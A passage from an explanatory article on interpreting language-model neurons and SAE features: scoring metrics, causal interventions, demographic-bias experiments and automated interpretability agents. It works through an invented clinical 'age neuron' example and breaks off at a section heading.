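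In tests on the image model ResNet-50, this method needed about one-thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy. It relied on a second model to predict which images showed the concept. For clinical notes, the program that finds ages and illnesses could make these predictions.

Raters also make mistakes, which are a particular problem for rare concepts. The researchers measured an error rate of 13 percent on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. Suppose a concept appears in 1 percent of inputs and two of three raters report it. A majority vote would accept it, but Bayes' rule gives a probability of only 6 percent that the concept is present. If all three report it, the probability is 75 percent. Using such probabilities as labels cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

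Together, the two savings reduced the estimated cost of the full study from $108,000 to $720, but the correlation estimates were still rough. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the later version of the study, reports an expected error of 20 to 25 percent in the correlation when using three raters and 180 inputs per neuron. With errors that large, a single comparison between readings with true correlations of 0.86 and 0.80 would not reliably show which was better, but a comparison between 0.86 and 0.53 usually would.

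### Scores that do not depend on the explanation

Liu and colleagues still used simulation to score their explanations in 2026. Many other studies give the model a simpler task. In detection, it receives a text and an explanation and predicts whether the unit fires. In fuzzing, it receives a text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

*Semantic Regexes* groups such metrics by the error they catch. Metrics that use new texts generated from a description penalise descriptions that are too broad, while those that match a description to known activating texts penalise ones that are too narrow. An investigator who reports only one type of metric will therefore miss one of these errors.

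A model can also do well at these tasks for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that, in public fuzzing data, simple rules that never used the explanation outperformed the language-model scorers on every stored set it measured. In the simulation data from Bills and colleagues' project, a rule based only on the order of the excerpts outperformed the GPT-4 simulator.

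For the age neuron, such a clue could arise if the program that prepared the excerpts always cut them so that the activating token fell in the same position. A scorer could then learn to answer yes whenever the mark was there, and "stated age" and "football scores" would score equally well. The study recommends cutting excerpts at random points and reporting, next to every result, the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation. It did not find that these clues changed the ranking of features, so comparisons may be more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

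Rival descriptions must also be scored by the same procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* attributes most of the variation in automated scores to choices in the pipeline. If one team reports 0.8 for "stated age" and another reports 0.7 for "risk factors", the difference may come from the scoring model, the prompt or the choice of texts. The investigator should rescore both descriptions on the same notes with the same scorer.

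A description with a high score may also fit other neurons. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that if two features fire on the same test texts and have the same explanation, their detection scores must be equal. In its data, more than 100 features shared the label "plural nouns". The paper also predicts that selecting explanations by score will favour generic ones that fit a whole group of features.

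A hospital that wants to monitor the model's use of age needs to know whether other neurons also respond to age, though this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the age neuron does. If 40 neurons fire on the same notes about patients over 65, "age over 65" has the same IoU of 0.82 for each of them, and the score doesn't distinguish the ones that affect the model's recommendations.

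## Testing what the neuron does to the model's output

An investigator can find out which of the 40 neurons affect the model's recommendations by changing each neuron's activation while the model processes a text and observing how the output changes.

### Encoded and used

Huang and colleagues separate the concepts that a neuron encodes from the concepts that the model uses, a distinction they take from Antverg and Belinkov. The weights of a feed-forward layer show how the two can come apart. The input weights w_j determine when neuron j is active. Its output weights, a vector v_j, determine what it adds to the token's vector:

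contribution of neuron j = a_j v_j,

where a_j is the neuron's activation. Contrast tests and the scores for rival descriptions measure only a_j, so they give the same results whatever v_j is.

Suppose two neurons in the same layer have identical input weights but opposite output weights, v and −v. Their activations are equal on every text, so "age over 65" fits both equally well. But their contributions cancel, so the later layers receive nothing from the pair. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence in a trained model. More likely, the later layers are insensitive to the neuron's output direction, v_j.

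A neuron can also affect the output in ways irrelevant to the hospital's question. One that fires at "82" in "The patient is 82" might only make "years old" more likely to come next. Removing it would then change the model's wording but not its ranking of treatments.

### Ablation, steering and interchange

The three common interventions share one procedure:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the probabilities of the possible next tokens.
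2. Run it on the same prompt again, and replace the neuron's activation at a chosen token with another number.
3. Let the remaining layers compute as usual from the changed number, and compare the new probabilities with the old ones.

They differ in the number that the investigator inserts.

Ablation usually replaces a neuron's activation with zero. Suppose the age neuron's activation at "82" is 3.2 in "Long-standing hypertension and type 2 diabetes. The patient is 82" (an invented figure, like all the results for this neuron). Setting it to zero shows what the neuron contributes to the model's output on this text. If a neuron's activation is almost never zero, its average is a better replacement, because zero would put the model in a state it doesn't normally reach.

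Steering adds to the neuron's activation or fixes it at a high value, often on a text where the neuron would otherwise be inactive. It shows what effects the neuron can have on the output, which may include effects it doesn't ordinarily have. If the value is too large, the output stops making sense. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, amplified an SAE feature of Gemma 2 that fires on the word "primary". At medium strength the model wrote an ordinary sentence about a teacher, and at high strength it mostly repeated "school".

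An interchange intervention inserts the activation from another text. The investigator chooses a base text b and a source text s, and runs the model on b with the neuron's activation taken from s. If the neuron carries the concept that the answer depends on, then

output(b, with a_j set to a_j(s)) = output(s).

Huang and colleagues give the example of running the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with the neuron's activation taken from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

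For a single neuron, the swap transfers only one number. If the activation is 0.3 in both a note about a 35-year-old and a listing for a bookshelf, the two texts produce the same intervention. The advantage over steering is that the swap uses a value the neuron takes on real text.

### Three prompts for the age neuron

Each of the following prompts begins with the note that mentions hypertension, diabetes and an age of 82. The investigator lowers the neuron's activation at "82" from 3.2 to 0.3, its value when the same note gives the age as 35.

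| How the prompt continues | Usual answer | Reading under test | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In ten years, the patient will be" | 92 | stated age | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| "The patient's risk of a stroke is" | high | risk factors | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| "The usual word for someone of this age is" | elderly | old people | 0.66 | 0.41 |

The investigator should repeat the procedure on other neurons with similar activations. If lowering any of them also reduced "high" to about 0.52, the drop would reflect a general disturbance rather than this neuron's role.

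If the other neurons have little effect, the table shows that the model uses the age neuron when it assesses risk and chooses words, but hardly at all when it adds ten to the age. The stated-age reading could still be right, because attention can carry the number itself from "82" to the end of the prompt. The model may therefore not need the neuron for arithmetic. A neuron that encodes only whether a patient is old could not supply the exact answer either.

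If the first answer had changed to 45, the neuron could still have encoded two-digit numbers, because a neuron for numbers in general would have the same effect. A prompt such as "The dose is 82 mg. Ten milligrams more would be" would distinguish a neuron for age from one for numbers in general.

If all 40 neurons supply the same information, ablating one may change the output very little even though the model relies on the group. The investigator can ablate all 40 together, then try smaller groups.

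### What a changed risk answer shows

The drop in the second row is consistent with both the risk-factor reading and the age readings, because the model may infer a patient's risk from their age. If lowering the neuron makes the model treat the patient as younger, "high" becomes less likely even if the neuron has nothing to do with hypertension or diabetes.

The inference from health to age is much weaker. A model is unlikely to revise an age stated in the text just because the patient seems healthier, so the risk-factor reading predicts no change in the ten-year answer.

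Some invented probabilities illustrate this asymmetry. If the risk answer would change with probability 0.9 under the risk-factor reading and 0.8 under the age reading, a change favours the risk-factor reading by a factor of only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If the ten-year answer would change with probability 0.5 under the age reading and 0.02 under the risk-factor reading, a change favours the age reading by a factor of 25. If the ten-year answer didn't change, that would favour the risk-factor reading by a factor of only about 2.

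A better risk prompt uses a disease for which the two readings predict different results. Doctors usually first diagnose multiple sclerosis in people between 20 and 50, so an 82-year-old is unlikely to receive a new diagnosis. Lowering the neuron should make the model give a higher chance of one if the neuron encodes old age, but should leave the answer about the same if it encodes hypertension and diabetes.

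### Gender and race in clinical models

Researchers have run this kind of experiment on patients' gender and race. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) had four open-weight models write vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented patients with a given disease. One model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, made 94 percent of its patients with multiple sclerosis female, compared with about 76 percent of real patients in the US.

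To find where the models represent gender, Ahsan and colleagues took the feed-forward activations at "Male" in "The patient is Male" and inserted them at one token and one layer of the vignette prompt. For each position, they computed a rewrite score:

(p* − p) / (1 − p),

where p and p* are the probabilities of "Male" before and after the swap. If the swap raised the probability from 0.06 to 0.53 (invented figures), the score would be 0.5, because it achieved half of the possible increase. In OLMo-7B-Instruct, the score was highest at layer 18, on the last token of the disease's name. When the researchers at least doubled the inserted activations there, every vignette described a man.

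They repeated the experiment for race, using hepatitis B and sarcoidosis, which the models associate too strongly with Asian and Black patients, respectively. For the other three models, the table gives the share of vignettes that describe a patient of the intended gender or race after the intervention. The race figures are averages over three target races.

| Model | Target | One layer | One layer, scaled up | Neighbouring layers together |
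|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | male, multiple sclerosis | 0.23 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | race, hepatitis B | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 9B | male, sarcoidosis | 0.92 | 0.92 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | race, sarcoidosis | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| OLMo 2 32B | male, multiple sclerosis | 0.96 | 0.96 | – |
| OLMo 2 32B | race, sarcoidosis | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.76 |

One layer was enough to change gender in most cases, while changing race usually required several layers at once, so race seems to be spread across more layers in these models. Llama is a partial exception, since one layer changed gender in only 23 percent of vignettes until the researchers scaled up the activations. With scaling, the experiment resembles steering and no longer shows what the activations do at their normal strength.

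The source text doesn't have to mention gender for its activations to change the gender in a vignette. In OLMo-7B-Instruct, scaled activations from the word "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer also made every vignette male. This shows that the activations carry information about gender, but a whole layer's activations at "prostate" may also carry information about cancer, older men and much else.

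Ahsan and colleagues then collected 1,000 hospital summaries of female patients that mentioned anxiety but not depression, replaced gendered words with "patient", and asked OLMo-7B-Instruct whether each patient was at risk of depression. This time they replaced the token's whole vector, at the end of the prompt. Across four wordings of the question, the model predicted a risk 3.5 ± 2.2 percentage points more often after the "female" swap than after the "male" one. The corresponding difference between Black and white patients was 8.25 ± 5.8 points.

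Those margins are wide, and the swap took place at a different position from the one found using the vignettes. The experiment therefore shows that inserted information about gender can change the prediction, but not that the layer-18 activations do so when the model reads a real note.

The depression result also illustrates the asymmetry. The "female" vector changed an answer about depression risk. Because we know where the vector came from, the natural explanation is that the model infers risk from gender, not that the vector encodes depression. An investigator who starts with an unlabelled neuron and sees only the changed risk answer doesn't have that information.

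### How many neurons it takes to change an answer

Ahsan and colleagues replaced thousands of values at a time. Huang and colleagues had earlier tested the effect of smaller sets of neurons, in the second half of their audit of GPT-4's explanations for GPT-2 XL. They chose concepts that together covered about 80,000 explanations, 27 percent of the total. For the concept of numbers, one task was unit conversion, where the model had to continue "The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles (" with 3.2. Other tasks asked for the capital of a country or the past tense of a verb. They used only tasks that the model solved perfectly, so that a wrong answer after the swap could not come from a lack of ability.

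For each concept, they ranked the neurons in a layer by how well GPT-4's explanation linked them to it, then swapped the activations of the top K percent between two prompts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the model then gave the source prompt's answer. They compared this ranking with a random one and with one based on how selectively each neuron fired on words for the concept.

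On most tasks, using the explanations to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing neurons at random. The explanations did better than random choice on numbers, but still much worse than the selective-firing ranking.

Swapping every neuron in the first layer had a strong effect on all the tasks. In the middle and later layers, an effect appeared only when the researchers swapped several consecutive layers together. The 20 percent of first-layer neurons that fired most selectively accounted for 80 percent of that layer's effect. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per layer, so 20 percent is 1,280 neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task on which a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

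That last result depends on a demanding criterion, because the model has to produce exactly the answer that belongs to the source text, and one number can hardly specify which of many capitals or distances that is. A shift in probability that leaves the top answer unchanged counts as a failure. In the stroke example, "high" fell from 0.74 to 0.52 but remained the most likely answer, so the age neuron would have an interchange accuracy of zero on that prompt. The result therefore rules out large, specific effects on these tasks, but not smaller ones.

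### Describing a unit by the words it promotes

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to describe a neuron or SAE feature, starting from its effect on the model's output.

The cheaper one, VocabProj, needs no text. It passes the unit's output vector v through the model's final normalisation step and multiplies the result by W_U, the matrix that turns a token's vector into a score (logit) for every word in the vocabulary:

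scores = W_U · LayerNorm(v).

A language model then writes a description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The description shows what the unit would promote if its output went straight to the end of the network, so it doesn't account for how the layers in between use that output.

The other method, TokenChange, includes those layers. It runs the model on 32 random excerpts, runs it again with the unit fixed at a high activation, and lists the tokens whose scores changed most on average. TokenChange therefore intervenes on the model, while VocabProj only reads the weights.

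One of their examples is a feature that fires on sentences about competition in business and promotes tokens about war. Neither the inputs nor the promoted tokens describe the feature well alone, but together they suggest that it promotes "war" in commercial and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". If the age neuron fired on stated ages and promoted "frail" and "geriatric", a description that combined both facts would be more useful to the hospital than one that gave only one of them. If it instead promoted "years" and "old", the neuron would probably affect only the model's wording.

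Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these descriptions with ones written from the texts that activate each unit most. To test how well a description captured a unit's effect on the output, they amplified that unit and two random units, then gave the description and the three resulting sets of texts to a second language model acting as judge. The description passed if the judge matched it to the right set, which would happen a third of the time by guessing. They kept the overall change in the first model's predictions the same for every unit, so that the judge could not identify the right set from a stronger intervention.

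Descriptions from activating texts better predicted what activates a unit, while output-centric descriptions better predicted its effects. The gap varied between models and types of unit, reaching 15 to 30 percent at most. Combining all three sources generally gave the best results on both tests. The main exception was Llama's neurons, where a more elaborate method that uses simulation to select the best of several descriptions predicted activations most accurately.

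The test of effects uses amplified units, so a description can pass it even if the unit has little influence at its usual strength. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) instead estimates a feature's influence on a particular output token by multiplying the feature's actual activation on a text by a term for its connection to that token. A similar calculation gives each earlier token's contribution to the feature's activation. For the age neuron, it could show how much of the activation at "82" comes from "hypertension". The calculation treats attention and other nonlinear steps as fixed, so any large contribution should still be confirmed with an intervention.

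### Units that detect and units that drive

Arad and colleagues measured how often SAE features do both jobs. They start from the 20 tokens that a projection like VocabProj ranks highest for a feature. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and compute

output score = P(after) − P(before), where P = (1 − r/V) · p.

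Here p is the probability of the best-ranked token from the list, r is its rank among all tokens, and V is the vocabulary size. The score is close to 1 if amplifying the feature makes one of the listed tokens almost certain.

The "primary" feature in layer 8 fires on the word (input score 0.82) but does almost nothing to make the model write it (output score 0.000005). A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When the researchers amplified it by the right amount, the model continued a sentence beginning "She saw" by describing a girl whose hair was a mess.

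Of 6,800 features in two sizes of Gemma 2, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the network and output scores in the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both. So if the age neuron is in an early layer, it may well detect ages without directly making the model produce words about age.

The input score only counts tokens that a unit both fires on and promotes, so a unit with a low score may still detect something. For example, a neuron that fired on "82" and promoted "elderly" would have an input score of zero, even though it would detect old age very well.

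The paper's practical claim is that choosing features by their output score makes steering two to three times as effective. That figure compares the filtered features with another team's published results for SAE steering. Filtering the researchers' own features raised the score on the same benchmark from 0.293 to 0.546 (1.9 times) at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 (1.2 times) at layer 31. Filtering clearly helps, but some of the two- to threefold improvement must come from other differences between the two teams' experiments. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 on this benchmark.

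*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that, on several tasks, the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering it.

### Effects that vary from text to text

A unit that clearly affects the output may still affect it differently in each text. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two roles an SAE feature can have. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as the country a city belongs to. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, whatever that word is.

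They first tested whether the pointer-like features affected the model's answers. In one task, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to groups of words, and the model has to give the right label for a new list. Ablating nine features together reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent. As a control, they ablated 20 other sets of nine features, matched for how often and how strongly they fire, and accuracy averaged 93.6 percent. This shows that the nine features matter as a group, but not that each one is necessary.

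Then they removed single features in many contexts and recorded the change in the model's scores for all output tokens:

Δ(c) = scores without the feature − scores with the feature, in context c.

If a feature always has the same kind of effect, these lists of changes point in the same direction, and the cosine similarity between any two of them is close to 1. Only 3 of 239 pointer-like candidates and 25 of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data had a consistent direction. However, between 14 and 36 percent of those value-like features, depending on the type of autoencoder, had effects that varied along only a few directions.

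A neuron that encodes one concept can affect the output differently in different prompts, so varied effects are not evidence that it encodes several. For example, removing the age neuron might lower only the score of "elderly" in a sentence about a neighbour and only the score of "high" in a question about stroke risk. These two changes would have a cosine similarity of zero, yet both could follow from the person being old. An investigator who tested only one prompt would see only one of these effects and might label the neuron based on it.

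The distinction also suggests that the age neuron may help the model copy a number it will need again, for instance when a summary refers to "the 82-year-old". If so, ablating the neuron would lower the probability of "82" in one note and "35" in another. This would support a version of the two-digit reading, but only if ablation had the same effect on numbers describing doses and bookshelves.

All of Hoang and colleagues' results come from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Arad and colleagues found few features in the middle layers that directly affect particular words, so consistent effects may be more common in later layers.

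### The disjunction problem

Philosophers have debated a similar question about animals for decades. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described fibres in the frog's optic nerve that respond to small dark objects moving across its field of view. A frog snaps at such objects, which in a pond are mostly flies, but it also snaps at lead pellets. The fibres' response could represent flies, food, or small dark moving things.

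On one simple theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Since flies and pellets both cause the frog's response, the response would represent "fly or pellet", and the frog would be right even when it snaps at a lead pellet. No state could ever misrepresent anything, which Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem.

The age neuron raises the same difficulty. In the contrast tests, it responded almost as strongly to "The patient is not 82" as to "The patient is 82". If what activates the neuron determines what it encodes, it encodes the mention of an old age, and its response to both sentences is correct. If it encodes that the patient is old, its response to "The patient is not 82" is wrong.

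Some philosophers argue that what a signal represents depends on how it is used. For Ruth Millikan, content depends on what the systems that use the signal need to perform their function. The frog's feeding system needs food, so the signal represents food and is wrong when the pellet triggers it. Karen Neander argues instead that content depends on what the detector has the function of responding to. On her account, the signal represents something small, dark and moving, so it is correct when the pellet triggers it. Both appeal to biological function, but they disagree about whether a signal's use determines its content.

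Intervening on the neuron provides evidence about how later layers use its activation. Suppose a high activation leads them to make the output fit an old patient, with "elderly" more likely and a new multiple sclerosis diagnosis less likely. Millikan's approach would then support the reading "the patient is old", and the neuron's response to "not 82" would be an error. An approach like Neander's would support "an old age is mentioned", and any error would arise in the later layers. An investigator can report when the neuron fires and what it changes without choosing between these accounts.

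Fodor objected that evolutionary history cannot settle whether a frog's visual signal represents "fly" or "small dark moving thing" if the two always coincided where frogs evolved, because catching one meant catching the other. Similarly, if every old patient in a language model's training text had hypertension, a neuron that tracked old age would have improved the model's predictions as much as one that tracked hypertension, so the neuron's training history would give no reason to prefer one reading.

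## Automated agents that propose and test readings

The contrast tests for the age neuron required dozens of hand-written texts. Nobody could write that many for every neuron in a model, so researchers have begun to use agents for this work. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as measuring a neuron's activation on a new text, and uses the result to choose the next one.

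### Why one pass stops too early

Most automatic labels come from a single pass over a unit's top-activating texts. If those texts are all about elderly patients, the label "elderly patients" fits each one, and no step in the procedure could show that it's wrong. Bills and colleagues' method scores the label afterwards but doesn't use the score to revise it.

NeuronScope does revise its explanations, but only against texts it has already collected. An agent can write the text that the collection lacks.

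SAIA (2025), a vision agent, first proposed that a vision model was responding to educational settings, then narrowed this to direct interaction with children. Photographs of classrooms usually show both. To separate the two readings, an agent needs pictures that show only one, such as an empty classroom or an adult playing with a child in a park.

### One loop for the age neuron

Suppose an agent reads the age neuron's top texts and first proposes the reading "elderly patients". In each round, it looks for a text that contradicts its current reading. The activations are invented, and those for texts from the earlier contrast tests are unchanged.

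| Current reading | Text that contradicts it | Predicted | Measured | Revised reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| elderly patients | "The patient collected her pension and steadied herself on her walking frame." | high | 0.3 | a patient's stated old age |
| a patient's stated old age | "The mayor's father is 82." | low | 2.9 | a person's stated old age |
| a person's stated age, if 60 or over | "The patient is 60." | high | 0.2 | a person's stated age, above a boundary in the sixties |
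| a person's stated age, above a boundary in the sixties | "The letter is wrong. The patient is not 82." | low | 2.8 | any mention of such an age, true or not |

Before the third round, the agent had to replace "old" with a number, because the word was too vague for any measurement to disprove. The final reading is narrower than "elderly patients" because it requires an explicit age above a boundary, but it also includes people who are not patients and ages that appear in negated statements.

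An agent that looked only for confirming examples would have stopped in the first round. It might have written "The patient is 82" and "An 88-year-old woman came in with a cough", measured high activations on both, and accepted the reading "elderly patients". Both texts also fit "stated old age" and "two-digit numbers", so they can't show which of the three readings is right.

### Positive tests and near misses

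Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, apply a loop of this kind to SAE features with an agent of the same name. GPT-5 reads ten texts that strongly activate the feature and proposes four readings, including at least one about what should not activate it. For each reading, it writes a test text and measures the activation. It then accepts the reading, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries another text. A review step can lead to further tests, but after three reviews the agent must write its final label.

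In one case, Neuronpedia's label for a feature of Qwen3 4B described negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", which did not activate the feature, and narrowed the label to "can't". In another case, it found that a feature for locks in program code did not respond to "He turned the lock on the door."

Han and colleagues compared SAGE's labels with single-pass labels from Neuronpedia's method, using GPT-5 and the same top texts for both. They tested ten features in each of 12 layers, with four layers from each of three models. Their first measure, generative accuracy, is the share of new texts written from a label that strongly activate the feature. Averaged over the 12 layers, it was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for the single-pass method. Their second measure is the correlation between activations predicted from the label and actual activations on held-out texts. The difference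 was smaller on this measure, with 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for the single-pass method.

The first gain is larger partly because generative accuracy resembles the test inside SAGE's own loop. Like other scores based on generated texts, generative accuracy tends not to detect when a label is too narrow, so the support for the narrower label here comes from the zeros for "won't" and "don't" rather than from that score.

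A text counts as a success if its activation exceeds half of the highest value among the top ten texts. For the age neuron, the highest value is 5.8, so the threshold is 2.9. "The patient is 82" passes with 3.0, while "The patient is not 82" fails with 2.8. Although the activations differ by only 0.2, an agent that recorded only passes and failures would conclude that the neuron distinguishes affirmed ages from denied ones.

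DAFI, a more recent agent from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *From Input to Output*, gives near misses the same weight as positive tests. A language model writes positive texts, which fit a label, and near misses, which are similar but fall just outside it. The input score is the harmonic mean of the share of positive texts that activate the feature and the share of near misses that do not. On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, these shares were 84.6 and 72.8 percent for SAGE's labels and 91.6 and 91.2 percent for DAFI's. More than a quarter of the near misses for SAGE's labels activated the feature.

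The comparison favours DAFI because DAFI revises its labels to raise the score being compared. It runs for up to ten rounds and reports the scores of the best round. As with PRISM's best of five labels, choosing the best result makes the score higher than it would be on new texts. A fairer test would fix both agents' labels first, then test each agent's labels on newly written texts.

DAFI can also search for activating inputs without a corpus by putting almost every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template. This reveals words missing from the stored examples, but it can miss features that need context. For one feature, none of 255,994 tokens produced activation on its own. When the agent put "Despite" in front, 39 did, including "soundness" and "flawless". A scan of single tokens could similarly miss the age neuron if "82" activates it only after words such as "The patient is".

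### Describing both ends of a unit

DAFI also amplifies the feature in texts that activate it and describes the output tokens whose scores rise. It then writes a third description that connects what activates the feature to what the feature promotes. For example, one feature fires on "tourism" and raises the scores of place names such as "Malibu" and "Puglia", so its combined description is about moving from tourism to particular destinations.

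For 215 features, the descriptions of inputs and outputs both passed DAFI's tests. The input and output concepts were different but related in 64 percent of these features, as in the tourism example. They were the same in 29 percent and had no supported connection in 7 percent. These shares are approximate, since two researchers who independently classified 40 features agreed on only 70 percent of them. Even so, the results suggest that a label based only on activating texts often fails to describe what a feature promotes.

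The output score shows how a vague label can do well. In DAFI's first version, it was the share of the ten most promoted tokens that fitted the description, so a description broad enough to cover everything got full marks. The current version also subtracts a penalty for suppressed tokens:

output score = (increases that fit − decreases that fit) / all increases,

where the increases and decreases are changes in the tokens' scores.

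As an invented example, suppose amplifying the age neuron raises the scores of "frail", "pension" and "the" by a total of 4.0, including 0.4 for "the", and lowers the scores of "toddler" and "teenager" by a total of 3.0. The description "words about old age" fits 3.6 of the increase and none of the decrease, so it scores 3.6 / 4.0 = 0.9. "Words of any kind" fits all of both, so it scores (4.0 − 3.0) / 4.0 = 0.25. Without the penalty for fitting the decrease, this useless description would score 1.0, higher than "words about old age".

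DAFI's average output score was 66.7 percent, compared with 27.8 percent for TokenChange, the method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues that writes its description once. DAFI again had the advantage of selecting its best round.

Another concern is that the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote DAFI's descriptions and judged them. It judges which tokens fit a description and whether the connection between inputs and outputs makes sense, though it cannot alter the measured activations. When Liu and colleagues gave the same evidence to GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models agreed on 87 percent of pass-or-fail decisions about outputs and 80 percent of those about the connection.

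The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because at least 80 percent of DAFI's features had passed, and two judges who each passed 80 percent at random would agree 68 percent of the time. Human ratings provide stronger support. Two raters who did not see the scores agreed with DeepSeek's decisions about the connection on 95 and 92.5 percent of 40 features, though both were members of the research team.

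### Rewarding the highest activation

The feedback from tests can also train the model that writes the labels. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, start with the chat version of the model under study. Instead of example texts, it receives the SAE feature's direction, inserted among its own activations. It first learns to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels. Training then continues as follows:

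1. The explainer writes several candidate labels for a new feature.
2. A second language model writes texts that fit each candidate.
3. Each candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces.
4. Training makes the best candidate more likely and a clearly lower-scoring one less likely.

After two rounds of this training, the explainer writes a label without testing it. One feature's label began as "HTML tags and their attributes", changed to the opening tag for a table footnote, and ended as the tags for superscript text. Generative accuracy was 0 for the first two labels and 1 for the last.

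Across six layers in three models, SAEExplainer's generative accuracy was 3 to 9 percentage points higher than that of the best competing labels, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. But SAEExplainer's reward does not separate concepts that occur together. It depends only on the highest activation, so a label that lists many concepts has an advantage if any of them activates the feature.

The label "elderly patients with hypertension, diabetes and recent falls" might produce a text like the original note, which activates the age neuron at 5.8. The label "stated old age" might produce "The patient is 82", which activates it at 3.0. Training would favour the first label, although hypertension and diabetes together raise the activation by only 0.2.

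One label that He and colleagues present as a success has this form. It lists the programming language Dart, a library, a file, a class and two programming terms. A text containing nearly all of them produced an activation of 135.5, compared with a maximum of 80.6 in Neuronpedia's examples. This shows that the combination strongly activates the feature, but not which parts are necessary.

### Good tests, misread results

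Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, measured how well agents carry out such investigations. They reversed the usual task: an agent receives a concept, such as clinical symptom reports, and has to find the SAE feature that best represents it among 131,072 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. It writes texts, sees which features they activate, compares candidates and submits one. Ten agents attempted 20 tasks three times each. The researchers compared the submissions with reference features chosen by experts:

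| Measure (higher is better) | Expert feature | Best agent | Weakest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| separates the concept from near misses and unrelated texts | 98.9 | 92.9 (Kimi K3) | 83.4 (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| ranks high among all features on texts about the concept | 100.0 | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) | 46.9 (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| brings the concept into the output when amplified | 57.8 | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) | 20.5 (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
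| average of the three | 85.6 | 65.8 (Kimi K3) | 50.3 (GPT-5.6 Luna) |

The first two rows are biased in favor of the expert features, because the researchers used the evaluation texts when choosing those features and the second measure sets the expert's score at 100 by definition. The third row is better evidence of a gap, because the researchers chose the expert features mostly by their activations. The best agents found features that respond to the right texts but have only about half the expert features' effect on the output.

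Agents often designed good tests. While searching for a feature about cats, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that activated at 32.9 on a sentence about a cat. It then tried "Copycat killer", which gave 44.0, and "Catalytic converter", which gave 24.5. The candidate was responding to the letters "cat", so the agent rejected it.

But a good test doesn't help if the agent misreads the result. In one search for a feature that responds to Portuguese, the same agent compared a Portuguese passage with its English translation. It submitted a feature that activated more strongly on the English (4.5) than on the Portuguese (3.8).

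In the clinical task, the agent made an error similar to the problem with the age neuron. GLM-5.2 wrote a patient history with no symptoms, about a 55-year-old married accountant. The feature it had chosen activated at 70.3 on this text, but the agent dismissed this as negligible in its report. The feature probably responds to the way doctors describe patients, whether or not there are symptoms. When the researchers amplified it and asked Gemma to introduce itself, Gemma began by describing itself as a 32-year-old man with hypertension and type 2 diabetes.

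That example also shows that an agent's test texts can include concepts other than the one being tested. Two of the three patient descriptions that Tan and colleagues reproduce from this search state an age, although the task was about symptoms. If every text used to test the label "clinical notes" happened to mention an 80-year-old, the age neuron would respond to all of them and the label would look correct.

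When an agent ran the same search three times, all three runs ended with the same feature in only 20 to 55 percent of tasks, depending on the agent.

### What the extra tests cost

DAFI's experiments also compare token use, given below as the number of tokens that the language models processed or wrote per feature. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, was given the same task, once with a limited budget and once without.

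| Method | Features tested | Input score | Output score | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenChange | 100 | – | 27.8% | 5,000 |
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | – | 796,000 |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% | 758,000 |
| Claude Code, limited | 25 | 84.0% | 35.0% | 3.1 million |
| Claude Code, unlimited | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% | 13.3 million |

At DAFI's rate, labelling all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL would take about 233 billion tokens. Reusing notes from earlier investigations makes later ones shorter. After DAFI had worked on 120 features and recorded which revisions succeeded, the average number of rounds on 50 other features fell from 4.0 to 2.4, and the share of features that passed every test rose from 58 to 92 percent.

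The number of features being studied determines which source of activating texts requires processing the fewest tokens. For a single feature, DAFI's vocabulary scans processed about 0.6 million tokens, compared with 4.7 million for a pass through Neuronpedia's corpus. But one corpus pass serves any number of features, while the scans for 100 features processed 8.8 million tokens. A hospital interested in age could therefore use single-pass labels, which take little compute, to find a few dozen candidate features, and run an agent only on those.

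### Before accepting an agent's label

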